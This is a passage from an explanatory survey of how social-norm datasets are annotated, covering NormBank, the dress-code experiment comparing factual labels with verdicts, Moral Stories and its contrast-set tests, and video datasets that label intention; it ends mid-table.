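Conclusions like this are *non-monotonic*, which means that a new fact can reverse them. Ordinary deduction works differently. If all baristas are employees and Ana is a barista, then Ana is an employee, whatever else one learns about her. Now suppose one learns about Ana's coffee in stages:

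1. Ana is drinking coffee in a café, which is fine.
2. She is the barista and she is on shift, so it isn't fine.
3. Her manager has asked her to taste the new blend, so it is fine after all.

Ziems and colleagues also give a harder case. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and it is usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, but it isn't okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Neither being a waiter nor working makes drinking soda unacceptable on its own, so a model that considers each fact separately will get the combination wrong.

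NormBank describes such combinations with a frame called SCENE, which borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a stage performance. The last column shows the frame filled in for the barista.

| Part of the frame | What the lists contain | Barista example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 129 places | Café |
| Environment | 404 conditions, such as time of day, noise and country | Crowded |
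| Role | About 5.5 per setting | Barista |
| Personal attributes | 578 values, such as age group, religion and medical condition | Adult |
| Behaviour to judge | About 113 per setting | Drinking coffee |
| Other behaviour | Mostly typed in by workers | Serving customers |
| Label | Expected, okay, unexpected | Unexpected |

Social Chemistry's workers wrote norms for a given situation, whereas NormBank's workers were given a behaviour and invented situations for it. Given "spit at a dentist's office", a worker might enter that this is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or is a patient who is checking in. She would then look for conditions that make it okay or expected. This produces the contrasting cases that one-sentence rules lack. It also avoids the difficulty of the bakery film, where the annotator can't see whether the woman's number has come up, because a worker who invents the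 situation can decide that it has. A system watching a real queue would still have to find out whether someone's number has come up.

The three labels can be ambiguous because they mix what people do with what they approve of. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" as required by duty or very likely to happen, and "unexpected" as forbidden, taboo or very unlikely. Driving slightly over the speed limit is very likely and also forbidden, so it fits both labels. Reading a Welsh novel in a café in Texas is unlikely enough to count as unexpected, though nobody would mind.

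Neither dataset records whether the actor is a person or a machine. *Cultural Compass* (2026), a newer scheme, has fields for this and for the cultural and situational context of each norm.

### How NormBank's workers and models performed

Ziems and colleagues used a six-question test to select workers in the United States and wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of about 2,500 trial tasks. Workers earned a median of $30 an hour, including a bonus for every condition they added. The bonus encouraged detail, but it also rewarded conditions that made no difference to the verdict.

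The team didn't report agreement between workers because they considered inventing situations creative and subjective. Instead, they asked other people to evaluate a sample. These evaluators found that the conditions made sense together in 82.5% of cases, but accepted the label as correct in only 55%. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in background. For example, a worker who seemed to know a Cambodian New Year custom marked honouring one's ancestors as normal, while another who didn't know it marked it as unexpected. Some of the remaining 45% could also be mistakes. The figure doesn't distinguish the two, but 55% is low for training data in either case.

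RoBERTa was again the best of the small models that the team trained on the data, choosing the same label as the worker 75.4% of the time. It matched the labels more often than people accept them, but it was predicting what a worker would write. Workers who need a reason for "unexpected" may use similar details each time, which would give the model clues like those in the wording of exceptions.

The team also gave models a behaviour and a label and asked them to supply the conditions. Evaluators accepted 61.1% of the situations from a late version of GPT-3, compared with 55% of those that workers wrote. But GPT-3 tended to choose more ordinary situations, which are easier to get right.

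Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on NormBank before training it on another task, a moral choice between two options. This raised its accuracy on that task from 64.3% to 71.1%. Training it first on Social IQa, a general set of questions about social situations, raised accuracy to 70.9%, so little of the gain seems to have come from NormBank's detailed conditions.

### How quickly context multiplies

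Suppose a team wants a label for every combination of 10 settings, 10 roles, 5 age groups and 20 behaviours. The number of cells to fill is

10 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 10,000

Adding one more attribute with five values, such as how well the people know each other, raises the number of cells to 50,000. With five annotators per cell, the team would need 250,000 judgements. NormBank's lists are much longer. Its settings, roles and behaviours alone form roughly 80,000 combinations (129 × 5.5 × 113), so its 155,000 norms average about two per combination, before anyone specifies age, religion or the time of day.

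Many cells don't need a label. Some are absurd, such as a lifeguard on duty in a library, and in others the extra detail changes nothing, such as the hair colour of a barista drinking coffee. The effect of one fact can depend on others, as with the waiter's soda, where three facts matter together (soda, waiter, working). The team therefore can't calculate all 10,000 cells from one fixed effect per fact, which would mean estimating only 45 numbers (10 + 10 + 5 + 20). Giving every pair of facts its own effect adds 700 numbers, and covering the soda case also takes effects for every set of three, which adds another 4,500.

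A model therefore has to generalise from the cells that people labelled. It has to identify irrelevant details, apply what it has learned about baristas to bartenders, and detect when individually harmless facts are harmful in combination. NormBank's test covers only part of this. No pair of setting and behaviour in the test set appears in the training set, but the training set may contain the same setting with other behaviours, and the same behaviour in other settings.

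### When the relationship changes the verdict

Even a single attribute can be hard to generalise over. In *Your spouse needs professional help*, Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a message is appropriate given the relationship between the two people. "You're so grown up now!" is fine from a grandparent but not from an employee to her boss, and "Pull your car over!" is fine only from the police. It also matters who is speaking to whom within a relationship. A teacher may ask a student "Do you need help writing that?", but the same question from the student may sound rude.

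The dataset contains 12,236 judgements across 49 relationships. Annotators first decided whether anyone would plausibly say the message in that relationship, and then whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. The five annotators were all authors of the study. When two of them labelled 71 messages, their chance-corrected agreement on appropriateness was 0.46. They discussed their disagreements and found that many came from reading the message differently. For example, "At least you called him by his correct name" can be encouragement or an insult. After they settled what the messages meant and revised their labels, agreement rose to 0.92.

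Jurgens and colleagues consider the second figure more reliable. It suggests that people can share a norm and still give different labels because they imagine different situations. But it comes from two colleagues who had just discussed the cases, so 0.46 is probably a better guide to what strangers would produce.

The best model they trained scored 0.70 at finding inappropriate messages, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.40, and a standard toxicity detector, which ignores relationships, scored 0.16. The model did worst on friends and siblings, who may tease each other in ways that would offend anyone else. It also did poorly on family relationships when its training data included none of them, even though the data still included teachers and students, who differ in power much as parents and children do. It did better on workplace and professional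 relationships that were missing from its training data, where the topic is often enough to tell whether a message is appropriate.

The team then ran this model on 47,801 lines of film dialogue. Of the lines it classified as appropriate for the characters' own relationship, it classified about 19% as inappropriate for another. The true share may be lower, since the model tended to label appropriate lines as inappropriate.

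Larger models have since improved at judging the typical case, and *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that they predict average ratings of appropriateness better than individual people do. Giving a model more context doesn't reliably help. In *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), stating the relationship between two people often made a model's comments less like human ones, apparently because the model overweighted it. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested three models on false statements about a norm. Naming the country the norm supposedly came from didn't help them reject it, and two of the models followed it more often.

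Models also do much worse when nobody states the norm. *NormGym* (2026) had them work out local norms by interacting with others while completing a task. Claude Opus 5 completed the task about 96% of the time. It both completed the task and followed the norm only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for people and 91% for a language model that already knew the norm. The gap between 55% and 91% suggests that the main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than following it.

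A system can sometimes ask for the details it lacks. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) trained a model to choose the question whose answer would most affect the verdict on an act such as lying to a friend. *PragAlign* (2026) describes a reply-writing assistant that treats relationship, channel and audience as separate fields, and asks about an unknown one only if the answer could change the reply. Asking spares annotators from labelling every combination of details, but the system still needs contrasting examples like NormBank's to learn which details could change the verdict.

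## Asking for facts or asking for a verdict: the dress-code experiment

Even a system that knows every detail of a situation needs labels that show whether someone has broken a norm. One way to collect them is to ask annotators only for facts and let a program apply the rule. If a school bans short skirts, annotators mark which photographs show one, and the program counts those as violations. This method seems objective, and the team can reuse the labels if the rules change. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared it with asking people directly whether an outfit breaks the dress code. The factual labels produced more violations than the direct judgments did, and models trained on them reported too many.

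### Four codes and two groups of annotators

The team invented four codes after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. Each code has three conditions, and meeting any one of them breaks the code.

| Code | What breaks it | Average gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in a school or office | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
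| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

For each code, the team chose 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people in each group labelled each item. The first group answered yes or no to three factual questions, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the code. If someone answered yes to any of them, the team recorded that person's label for the item as a violation. The second group read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the judgement. Nobody worked in both groups for the same code.

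The team then compared the percentage of people in each group whose answers implied a violation. The last column of the table gives the average size of the difference across all items, regardless of which group was higher. Part of this difference is due to chance, because two groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by about 13 percentage points on average on an item that divides people evenly, and by less on clearer items.

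The direction of the gap is better evidence, since a gap due to chance would be equally likely to go either way. The factual questions produced more violations on average under all four codes. The difference was less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The group that answered them also said yes more often for 11 of the 12 individual features.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two groups' labels differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, with the other two codes in between. Up to 5% of items could pass this test by chance, so the evidence for comments comes from the average shift, not from individual items. Significant differences were usually more common where people disagreed about the facts. Among items with at least 20% disagreement in the first group, the share with significantly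 different labels was highest for meals, at 63%.

### How a majority label flips

The dress code bans short skirts. Suppose 12 of the 20 people in the first group say that a photograph shows a short skirt, and nobody marks any other feature. In the second group, 8 of 20 say that the outfit breaks the code. By majority vote, the first group's label is "violation" and the second group's is "acceptable". The two questions ought to have the same answer, but different people answered them, so nobody has contradicted themselves.

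With 20 people in each group, a change from 12 votes to 8 flips the majority label but is too small to count as significant. The percentage of items that differ significantly therefore doesn't show how many majority labels flip. A small gap can flip many labels if most items are close calls, while a drop from 95% to 75% flips none.

The flip also depends on the threshold the team sets for a violation. At 70%, neither group finds a violation, and at 30%, both do. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the difference between the groups persisted across a range of thresholds. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes majority voting as an implicit normative decision, because it gives every annotator equal weight, and recommends making such decisions explicit. For example, a medical question calls for annotators with medical training, whereas all members' views matter when a community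 sets its own norms. Soft labels of 60% and 40% would avoid the flip, but the 20-point gap would remain.

### Checks on context, wording and order

The second group knew what the judgement was for, which could change what words like "short" meant to them. A skirt may be short for an office but not for a night out. The team therefore ran a third condition, in which annotators answered the same factual questions but knew the general purpose, such as identifying clothes suitable for an office or school, or meals that are "healthy and wholesome".

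Annotators who were told the purpose of the question still gave factual labels that, on average, differed significantly from the verdicts. For meals and dogs, this added context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items whose factual labels differed significantly from the verdicts, from about 4% to 10%. Missing context is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. But these annotators still hadn't seen the code, so they didn't know that a single yes would mean the item violated it. This condition doesn't show how knowing the consequence of an answer would affect the labels.

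Two further checks changed the wording and order of the questions, and neither change made a significant difference. One check asked whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated it. The other asked for the verdict after the features instead of before them. The order was worth checking because an earlier study had found that jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated how likely he was to have committed the act. Both checks used only a subsample of the items, so they could have missed small effects.

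### What the models learned

The team trained two sets of models, one on factual labels and one on verdicts. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. They tested both sets against verdicts on items that neither had seen. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often.

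Some loss was expected, since only one set of models had trained on the kind of label used in the test. But the loss was as large as that from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or removing 50% to 95% of the data. A team could therefore discard half of its verdicts and still do about as well as with a full set of factual labels.

Changing the labels also helped more than changing the model. On comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT raised accuracy by 2.1% when both were trained on factual labels, while training ALBERT on verdicts instead raised it by 5.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because results for comments varied a lot between training runs. These models are small and old, but a stronger model probably wouldn't remove the problem, because the extra violations are in the labels and it would reproduce them more faithfully.

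Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train systems on factual labels and then use them to judge violations. They could identify only a few examples, including systems for checking dress on construction sites and supervising online exams, because developers seldom disclose how they collected their labels. They recommend publishing the questions that annotators answered and, at a minimum, testing a system against verdicts from the setting where people will use it. An MIT News article about the experiment mentions another possible remedy that the team had not yet tried, training a model on factual labels first and then on a small number of verdicts.

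### Is it leniency?

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A wrong answer about a fact merely misdescribes the world, whereas a wrong verdict may harm someone. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability p that a skirt counts as short. Let a be the cost of a false accusation and m the cost of missing a violation. She should answer "violation" only if the expected cost of accusing is lower than that of staying silent:

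(1 − p) × a < p × m, or p > a / (a + m)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, an annotator should answer yes whenever she is more than 50% sure. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she should answer yes only when she is more than 67% sure. An annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt is short would therefore mark it as short but still call the outfit acceptable, without contradicting herself.

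This explanation fits the larger differences on contested items, but it fits the comparison between codes less well. If annotators were mainly worried about harming the person being judged, the biggest gaps should have been for clothing and comments, which concern someone's appearance or words. Instead, they were for plates of food and dogs. The comparison isn't decisive, since the food and dog photographs may have included more close calls, and banning a dog does harm its owner. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

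People may also have read the code as something looser than a checklist. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) uses a legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, fixes the result once certain facts are present, while a standard leaves part of its content for the person applying it to decide. The four codes have the form of rules, but "large", "high" and "significant amount" are vague. Someone judging a calm, overweight beagle might decide that it isn't the kind of dog the building wanted to exclude. She would be interpreting the code by its purpose rather than being lenient. Replacing "large" with a weight in kilograms and telling annotators the dog's weight would help to separate the explanations, because it would leave her little to interpret or doubt.

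The method of combining answers may also widen the gap. Someone who carelessly answers yes to 10% of factual questions would, over three questions, falsely flag about 27% of innocuous items (1 − 0.9³). Someone equally careless who gives one verdict would falsely flag 10%. The second group marked individual features to justify a verdict they had just given, and a person who has cleared an outfit is unlikely to then mark its skirt as short. This could explain why the first group said yes more often even to single questions, so that result doesn't rule out an effect from combining answers.

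Finally, the groups may have contained different kinds of people. The team recruited for the conditions one at a time, and the verdict task took longer and paid slightly more. For the dress code, women made up 56% of those who reported their gender in the first group and 40% in the second. Balagopalan and colleagues report that demographic differences don't explain the gap, but they had demographic information for only some participants.

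The experiment shows convincingly that asking for facts and asking for a verdict aren't interchangeable, but it shows much less about why. A team choosing labels can act on this difference without knowing its cause.

### Which answer should count?

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the verdict as the correct label for a system meant to reproduce human judgement. A school might disagree, since it may want its dress code applied strictly and may worry that annotators are lenient only towards people they like. The team replies that factual data can be biased too. Some systems that predict reoffending learn from rearrest records, which depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest. The team also points out that courts rarely ask juries to report their findings of fact before reaching a verdict.

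For a written code, the choice between asking for facts and asking for a verdict seems to belong to the institution that wrote it. The case for verdicts is stronger with social norms, because there is no text to enforce, only what members of the group expect of one another. If most people who see a skirt as short still find it acceptable, the norm is probably looser than the words "no short skirts" suggest.

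Factual labels are still useful for explaining a verdict. In *NoRA* (2026), annotators of first-person video list 5 to 10 visible facts, then link them to reasons for acting, such as safety or politeness. They also note missing facts that could change the decision. The instructions forbid words such as "rude" in the list of facts. By that standard, several features in the 2023 codes aren't purely factual, because calling a comment "obscene" or a dog "not well groomed" is already a judgement.

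The experiment also differs from everyday judgements about norms. Its annotators were crowd workers in the United States and Canada with approval ratings above 98%, and their verdicts had no consequences for anyone. The team selected items in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample of photographs. They excluded features that depend on someone's state of mind, such as whether clothing is "sexually provocative", although many norms distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. Everyone in the verdict group also had the rule in writing, unlike anyone labelling the bakery clips.

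### Own views or one guideline

A team also has to decide whose standard annotators should apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In *descriptive* annotation, people give their own views, and the labels work like a detailed survey. In *prescriptive* annotation, people apply one view that the team has written into its guidelines. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

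To compare them, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people in the United Kingdom label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and can be used with more than two annotators.

| What annotators received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
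| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking for objective judgement made little difference without the detailed guidelines. Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving personal opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Agreement was low partly because the team used only posts that had divided earlier annotators two to one.

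The kappa of 0.78 shows only that people can apply a guideline consistently. When annotators apply a guideline, disagreement indicates an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guideline, but when they give their own views, it may reflect a real difference of opinion, which kappa can't distinguish from carelessness. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a project doesn't choose between these approaches, its labels record neither a range of opinions nor a single policy. Two of the 11 hate speech and abuse datasets they reviewed didn't clearly follow either approach.

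Balagopalan and colleagues also use the word "descriptive", but for factual labels. Their distinction concerns what annotators judge, while that of Röttger and colleagues concerns whose standard they use. A team can combine the choices in four ways:

| | Annotator's own standard | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | "Would you call this skirt short?" | "Does the skirt end more than 5 cm above the knee?" |
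| **Violation** | "Do you find this outfit unacceptable for school?" | "Does this outfit break the dress code?" |

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both approaches in the hate-speech study belong in the top row, because neither asks annotators whether someone broke a content policy. But the distinction between asking for facts and asking for a verdict seems less clear than that. The question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" doesn't mention a ban, but most people know that platforms remove hate speech. Similarly, the verdict group in the dress-code experiment had a written code but still had to decide for themselves what "short" means.

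None of the four questions is about what other people expect. Röttger and colleagues even told the group giving personal opinions to disregard whether others would find a post hateful. That instruction makes sense for an opinion survey, but it leaves out Bicchieri's normative expectations. A guideline includes them only if its writers first found out what the community expects.

### Whether models separate "likely" from "should"

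Language models face a related problem when a question could be about either what people do or what they ought to do. NormBank's label "expected" covers both, and the dispute over Delphi, a model that gives moral judgements, was partly about whether its answers described people's opinions or told them what was right. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish prediction from decision.

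Their benchmark contains 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and sentencing. Each describes two people with identical qualifications or circumstances who differ in race, gender, class or age. Under one prompt, the model predicts the likely real-world outcome. Under the other, it acts as the decision-maker and says what the outcome should be. A model that separates the two questions might predict that an employer will favour the white candidate, because discrimination is well documented, but treat both candidates equally when making the decision itself.

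The score is the share of scenarios in which a model treats both people equally when deciding, minus the share in which it does so when predicting. In customer service, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them equally in 100% of its decisions and 2% of its predictions, so its score there was 0.98. The table shows averages over six areas. In 255 scenarios, the decision prompt also told the model to select one candidate. This discouraged equal treatment, so Bhargava and colleagues repeated the test without that instruction.

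| Model | Score as first run | Score without the instruction to select one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.5 predicted equal outcomes in every hiring scenario. It may have answered what should happen, or it may have avoided guessing who would suffer discrimination. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations or measure whether a prediction is accurate. Bhargava and colleagues also didn't ask people the questions, so the benchmark doesn't show how sharply a human would distinguish between them.

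The results depend heavily on wording. In a smaller test with simpler prompts, removing the word "likely" lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score from 0.51 to 0.06. Removing "should" changed little, apparently because the prompt still called the model the sole decision-maker. The order of the candidates also mattered, because all six models tended to favour whichever came first when told to pick one of two, and the main test always listed the member of the more privileged group first. After averaging over both orders, Bhargava and colleagues found that all six models leaned towards the candidate from the less privileged group in hiring.

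## Labelling intention: Moral Stories and recordings of human action

The dress-code experiment left out states of mind, which can affect how people judge an action. When a man knocks into a stranger on a crowded platform, people excuse him if he stumbled and object if he shoved. The two movements can look the same on film, so a model that learns only from the movement will either label stumbles as wrong or label shoves as acceptable.

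Intention is hard to label because annotators have to infer it from what they can see, including the outcome. A shove that knocks a stranger down may therefore look more malicious than the same shove when the stranger keeps his balance. Asking the man who shoved him doesn't settle the question, because he has a reason to say he stumbled, and people sometimes don't know why they acted. He may also have had more than one aim, such as boarding a train and getting back at someone who had pushed him earlier.

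### Four things "intention" can mean

Suppose a woman pushes through a full carriage to reach the doors and spills a man's coffee. An annotation scheme could record four things about her state of mind.

| What the scheme records | Question for the annotator | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate aim | What was she trying to do? | Get off at this stop |
| Motive | Why did she want to do that? | Her son was waiting at school |
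| Foresight of harm | Did she expect that it might hurt or inconvenience someone? | Yes, she had seen the open cup |
| Deliberateness | Did she do it on purpose? | She pushed on purpose but didn't mean to spill the coffee |

The answers about aim, foresight and motive can vary independently. The woman can foresee the spill without aiming to cause it, and a good motive doesn't turn a push into an accident. Norms also differ in which answer matters. Lying depends on whether the speaker aimed to deceive, carelessness depends partly on what the person foresaw, and the sincerity of a compliment depends on the motive behind it.

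Deliberateness is also hard to label because it depends on how one describes the act. If the only question on the form is "was this intentional?", annotators thinking of the push will answer yes and those thinking of the coffee will answer no. They would appear to disagree about what the woman intended when they had only judged different acts.

### Moral Stories: the author supplies the intention

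If the person who invents a scene also writes down the intention, nobody has to infer it. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) collected 12,000 short stories this way. For each story, a crowd worker chose a norm from Social Chemistry 101, after the team had removed controversial ones, and wrote six sentences to go with it. The table shows one complete story, paraphrased.

| Part | Content |
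|---|---|
| Norm | You should be respectful of others at work |
| Situation | It is lunchtime in an open-plan office, where James sits close to his colleagues |
| Intention | James wants to eat at his desk while he finishes a project |
| Action that follows the norm | He goes out and buys a salad |
| Its consequence | He and his colleagues get their work done without much disruption |
| Action that violates the norm | He goes out and buys a curry |
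| Its consequence | The smell annoys his colleagues and disrupts their work |

The most important writing rule was that both actions had to achieve the intention. The intention also had to be reasonable and separate from the norm. For a norm about tipping, the intention could be to pay for a meal, which a person can do with or without leaving a tip. Workers had to avoid words such as "steal" or "politely" in the actions, so that a model couldn't identify the bad action by its vocabulary. The team collected about 14,000 stories and dropped about 2,000 after a round of checks. The remaining stories came from 130 writers, nearly all in the United States.

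These pairs are useful for training an assistant that pursues a goal for its user, because they contrast acceptable and unacceptable ways of reaching the same goal. But they can't teach a model how intention changes whether an action is acceptable, since the intention is the same in both halves of each pair. That would take pairs with the same action and different intentions. For example, James could buy the curry because he likes it, or to drive a colleague away from the next desk.

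The judged actions also include hardly any accidents, because the actor does each one to achieve an aim. In another story, Kim is playing baseball with his sister when their ball lands in a neighbour's yard. This accident is part of the situation, which has no label. The labelled actions are leaving a note to ask for the ball and cutting a hole in the fence to fetch it.

The stories also have no separate field for what the actor foresaw. Whether James was inconsiderate depends partly on whether he realised the curry would bother people, and no sentence in the story covers this. The consequence describes what happened, which may differ from what he expected.

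### What models did with the stories

Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to decide whether an action was moral, and gave it more of the story each time. The table shows its accuracy on stories chosen because their actions contained few telltale words.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action alone | 79% |
| Action and norm | 88% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 92% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% |

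The situation and intention together added four percentage points here, and one and three points on two other test sets. The team always added them as a pair, so the results don't show how much the intention contributed.

The rise to 99% is less impressive because writers tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, which let the model succeed by recognising whether the ending was pleasant. Its accuracy was 98% to 99% when it saw only the action and its consequence. Emelin and colleagues argue that this pattern mostly matches reality. They may be right about most cases, but their own data contains exceptions. In one story, a police interrogator treats a suspect with respect and learns nothing.

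A model that relies on how stories end would seriously misjudge intention. It would tend to excuse a man who tries to trip a colleague and misses, because nothing bad happens, and to condemn someone whose sensible plan fails through bad luck. Human observers risk the same error when they infer intention from outcomes, and here the training data encourages it.

Models that wrote actions themselves were better at achieving the intention than at following instructions about the norm. Moral Stories had BART, another small language model, write actions that achieved the intention while either following or breaking the norm, as instructed. Three workers rated each of 200 results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results averaged 0.81 for achieving the intention and 0.66 for following or breaking the norm as instructed. In a story about keeping dogs on a leash, James wants to tire out his border collie.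 BART wrote that he takes her on long walks, which achieves his aim, but didn't mention a leash.

Emelin and colleagues then made the model work in stages. It wrote ten possible actions, and a classifier chose the best. Another model predicted the consequence of that action, and BART used the prediction to write new actions. This raised the score for the norm to 0.89 but left the score for the intention almost unchanged at 0.82. Predicting consequences seems to have helped the model account for how an action would affect other people.

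### When a few words change the verdict

A classifier that scores 99% might understand the stories or might rely on shortcuts. To investigate, Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested a version of RoBERTa trained on whole stories from Moral Stories, including the consequences. He used contrast sets, which are test items altered slightly to see whether a model changes its answer when it should. His main result is that accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51% after edits as small as three to five words. He attributes the 99.8% figure to the dataset's creators; his own model scored 99.6% on the unedited stories.

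| What Fitzgerald changed | Items | Should the label change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | – | 99.6% |
| Names or genders | 324 | No | 100% |
| The norm | 333 | No | 98.2% |
| Wording that hints at the wrong label | 328 | No | 71.7% |
| Facts of the story | 188 | Yes | 51.6% |

Some of the factual edits changed the intention. In one original story, Todd wants to get ready for the next school day but cleans his sneakers and then does badly in a test, so his action counts as immoral. Fitzgerald changed Todd's goal to getting ready for a dance that evening, which makes cleaning his sneakers sensible. The two versions come close to the kind of pair that Moral Stories lacks, in which the same action has two different intentions.

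Fitzgerald reversed the correct label in every item, so a classifier that ignored his edits would have scored close to zero. With an accuracy of 51.6%, the classifier seems to have changed its answer in about half the cases. That is poor, and close to the score expected from guessing between two answers, but it means the model responded to many of the edits. It did better when he changed the setting (25 of 35 correct) than when he changed an object (6 of 23), for example by replacing the cigarettes that a child gives her classmates with candy cigarettes. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

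Several edits were also much longer than five words. In one story, Lori takes a restful holiday from a stressful job. In the edited version, she leaves her newborn baby in its crib and comes home to find it dead. A classifier needs much less understanding to respond to this edit than to the word "candy".

Fitzgerald chose the new labels himself and reports no check by a second annotator, though some of them are debatable. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail, and the crew are annoyed. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and relabelled the call as moral. Many people would say a rusty nail justifies seeing a doctor but not calling an ambulance. The crew's annoyance also stayed in the story, so a classifier that relied on endings would have kept its old answer. The accuracy figure counts it as an error whether the classifier missed the changed detail or reasonably disagreed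 with Fitzgerald's label.

The edits to wording raise a similar doubt, this time about motive. Some of them stated a verdict, such as that a character "behaves inappropriately", and the classifier was wrong on 23% of those. Others were subtler. In one story, Pauline tells Kathy that her cookies taste terrible and spits out the bite she took. Fitzgerald added that Pauline was being honest because she wanted to help her friend. He treated this as a biased description of the same act, so he kept the label. But he had given Pauline a motive, and a person could reasonably judge her less harshly because of it. The classifier was wrong on 41% of the subtler edits, and some of those errors may have been sensible responses to new information.

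The result for the norms may be the most worrying, although Fitzgerald considers the effect negligible. He replaced norms with irrelevant or misleading ones, such as "It's rude to let people sleep in too late" in place of a norm against waking people. He kept the original labels because he thinks a classifier should disregard a misleading norm. But in Moral Stories, an action's label is relative to the norm supplied with it. A classifier that gives the same answer whichever norm it receives isn't applying the norm, and would give the same answer for a household where everyone expects to be woken early.

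The original labels fit the stories as written, though changing a single word in a story can make its label wrong. The test suggests that the training pairs made the task too easy. The two actions in a story usually differ in many words and lead to very different endings, so a model can tell them apart without finding the detail that determines the label. Adding pairs that differ only in that detail would make this shortcut less useful. Fitzgerald tested one classifier built on a model from 2019, so his figures don't show how well current language models would perform.

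### Inferring intention from recordings

A system that watches people can't rely on an author to state what those people want. Some projects, such as NoRA, avoid this problem by not labelling private intentions, while others, such as the dialogue dataset NormGenesis, label what speakers intend. Three earlier video datasets show what annotators can infer about immediate aims, accidents and motives.

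#### Whether a pedestrian wants to cross

*PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset for driving systems, which need to predict whether someone at the roadside is about to step out. The label concerns whether a pedestrian has the immediate aim of crossing the road. The dataset's page lists three groups of pedestrians.

| Label | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Intends to cross and crosses | 519 |
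| Intends to cross and doesn't cross | 894 |
| Doesn't intend to cross | 429 |

About 63% of the people labelled as intending to cross didn't cross, perhaps because traffic kept them waiting. Inferring intention from the outcome would have grouped these 894 people with those who had no wish to cross. A driving system needs to distinguish the two groups, because someone waiting for a gap may step out at any moment.

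The team's model estimated intention with 79% accuracy, but 77% of the pedestrians in the full dataset have the label "intends to cross". If the test set had the same mix, a program that always gave that answer would do almost as well. The team also found that adding intention to a pedestrian's observed movement improved predictions of where the person would go, which is better evidence that the labels contain useful information.

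Crossing a road is an unusually easy aim to label because there are only two options, and people reveal their choice by where they stand and look. The label doesn't cover why someone wants to cross, which isn't needed to predict their path. But the reason may matter a great deal for a norm, since a man who crosses to help someone who has fallen has the same immediate aim as one who crosses to avoid helping.

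#### When an action goes wrong

To study accidents, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, gathered 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in all, from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. In one clip, a person tries to jump off a raft but trips into the sea. Ordinary video datasets contain few accidents because the people in them are usually competent.

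Crowd workers said whether each clip contained any unintentional action and marked the moment when failure began, which the team defined as the point when actions "start to become unintentional". Three workers labelled each clip, and a fourth labelled the test set to measure agreement. The median spread of the three marks was about half a second, in clips with a median length of 7.6 seconds. The table compares the fourth worker with the team's best model and with a fixed guess that doesn't depend on what happens in the clip.

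| | Within 1 second | Within a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth worker | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Best model | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Fixed guess | 53.1% | 21.0% |

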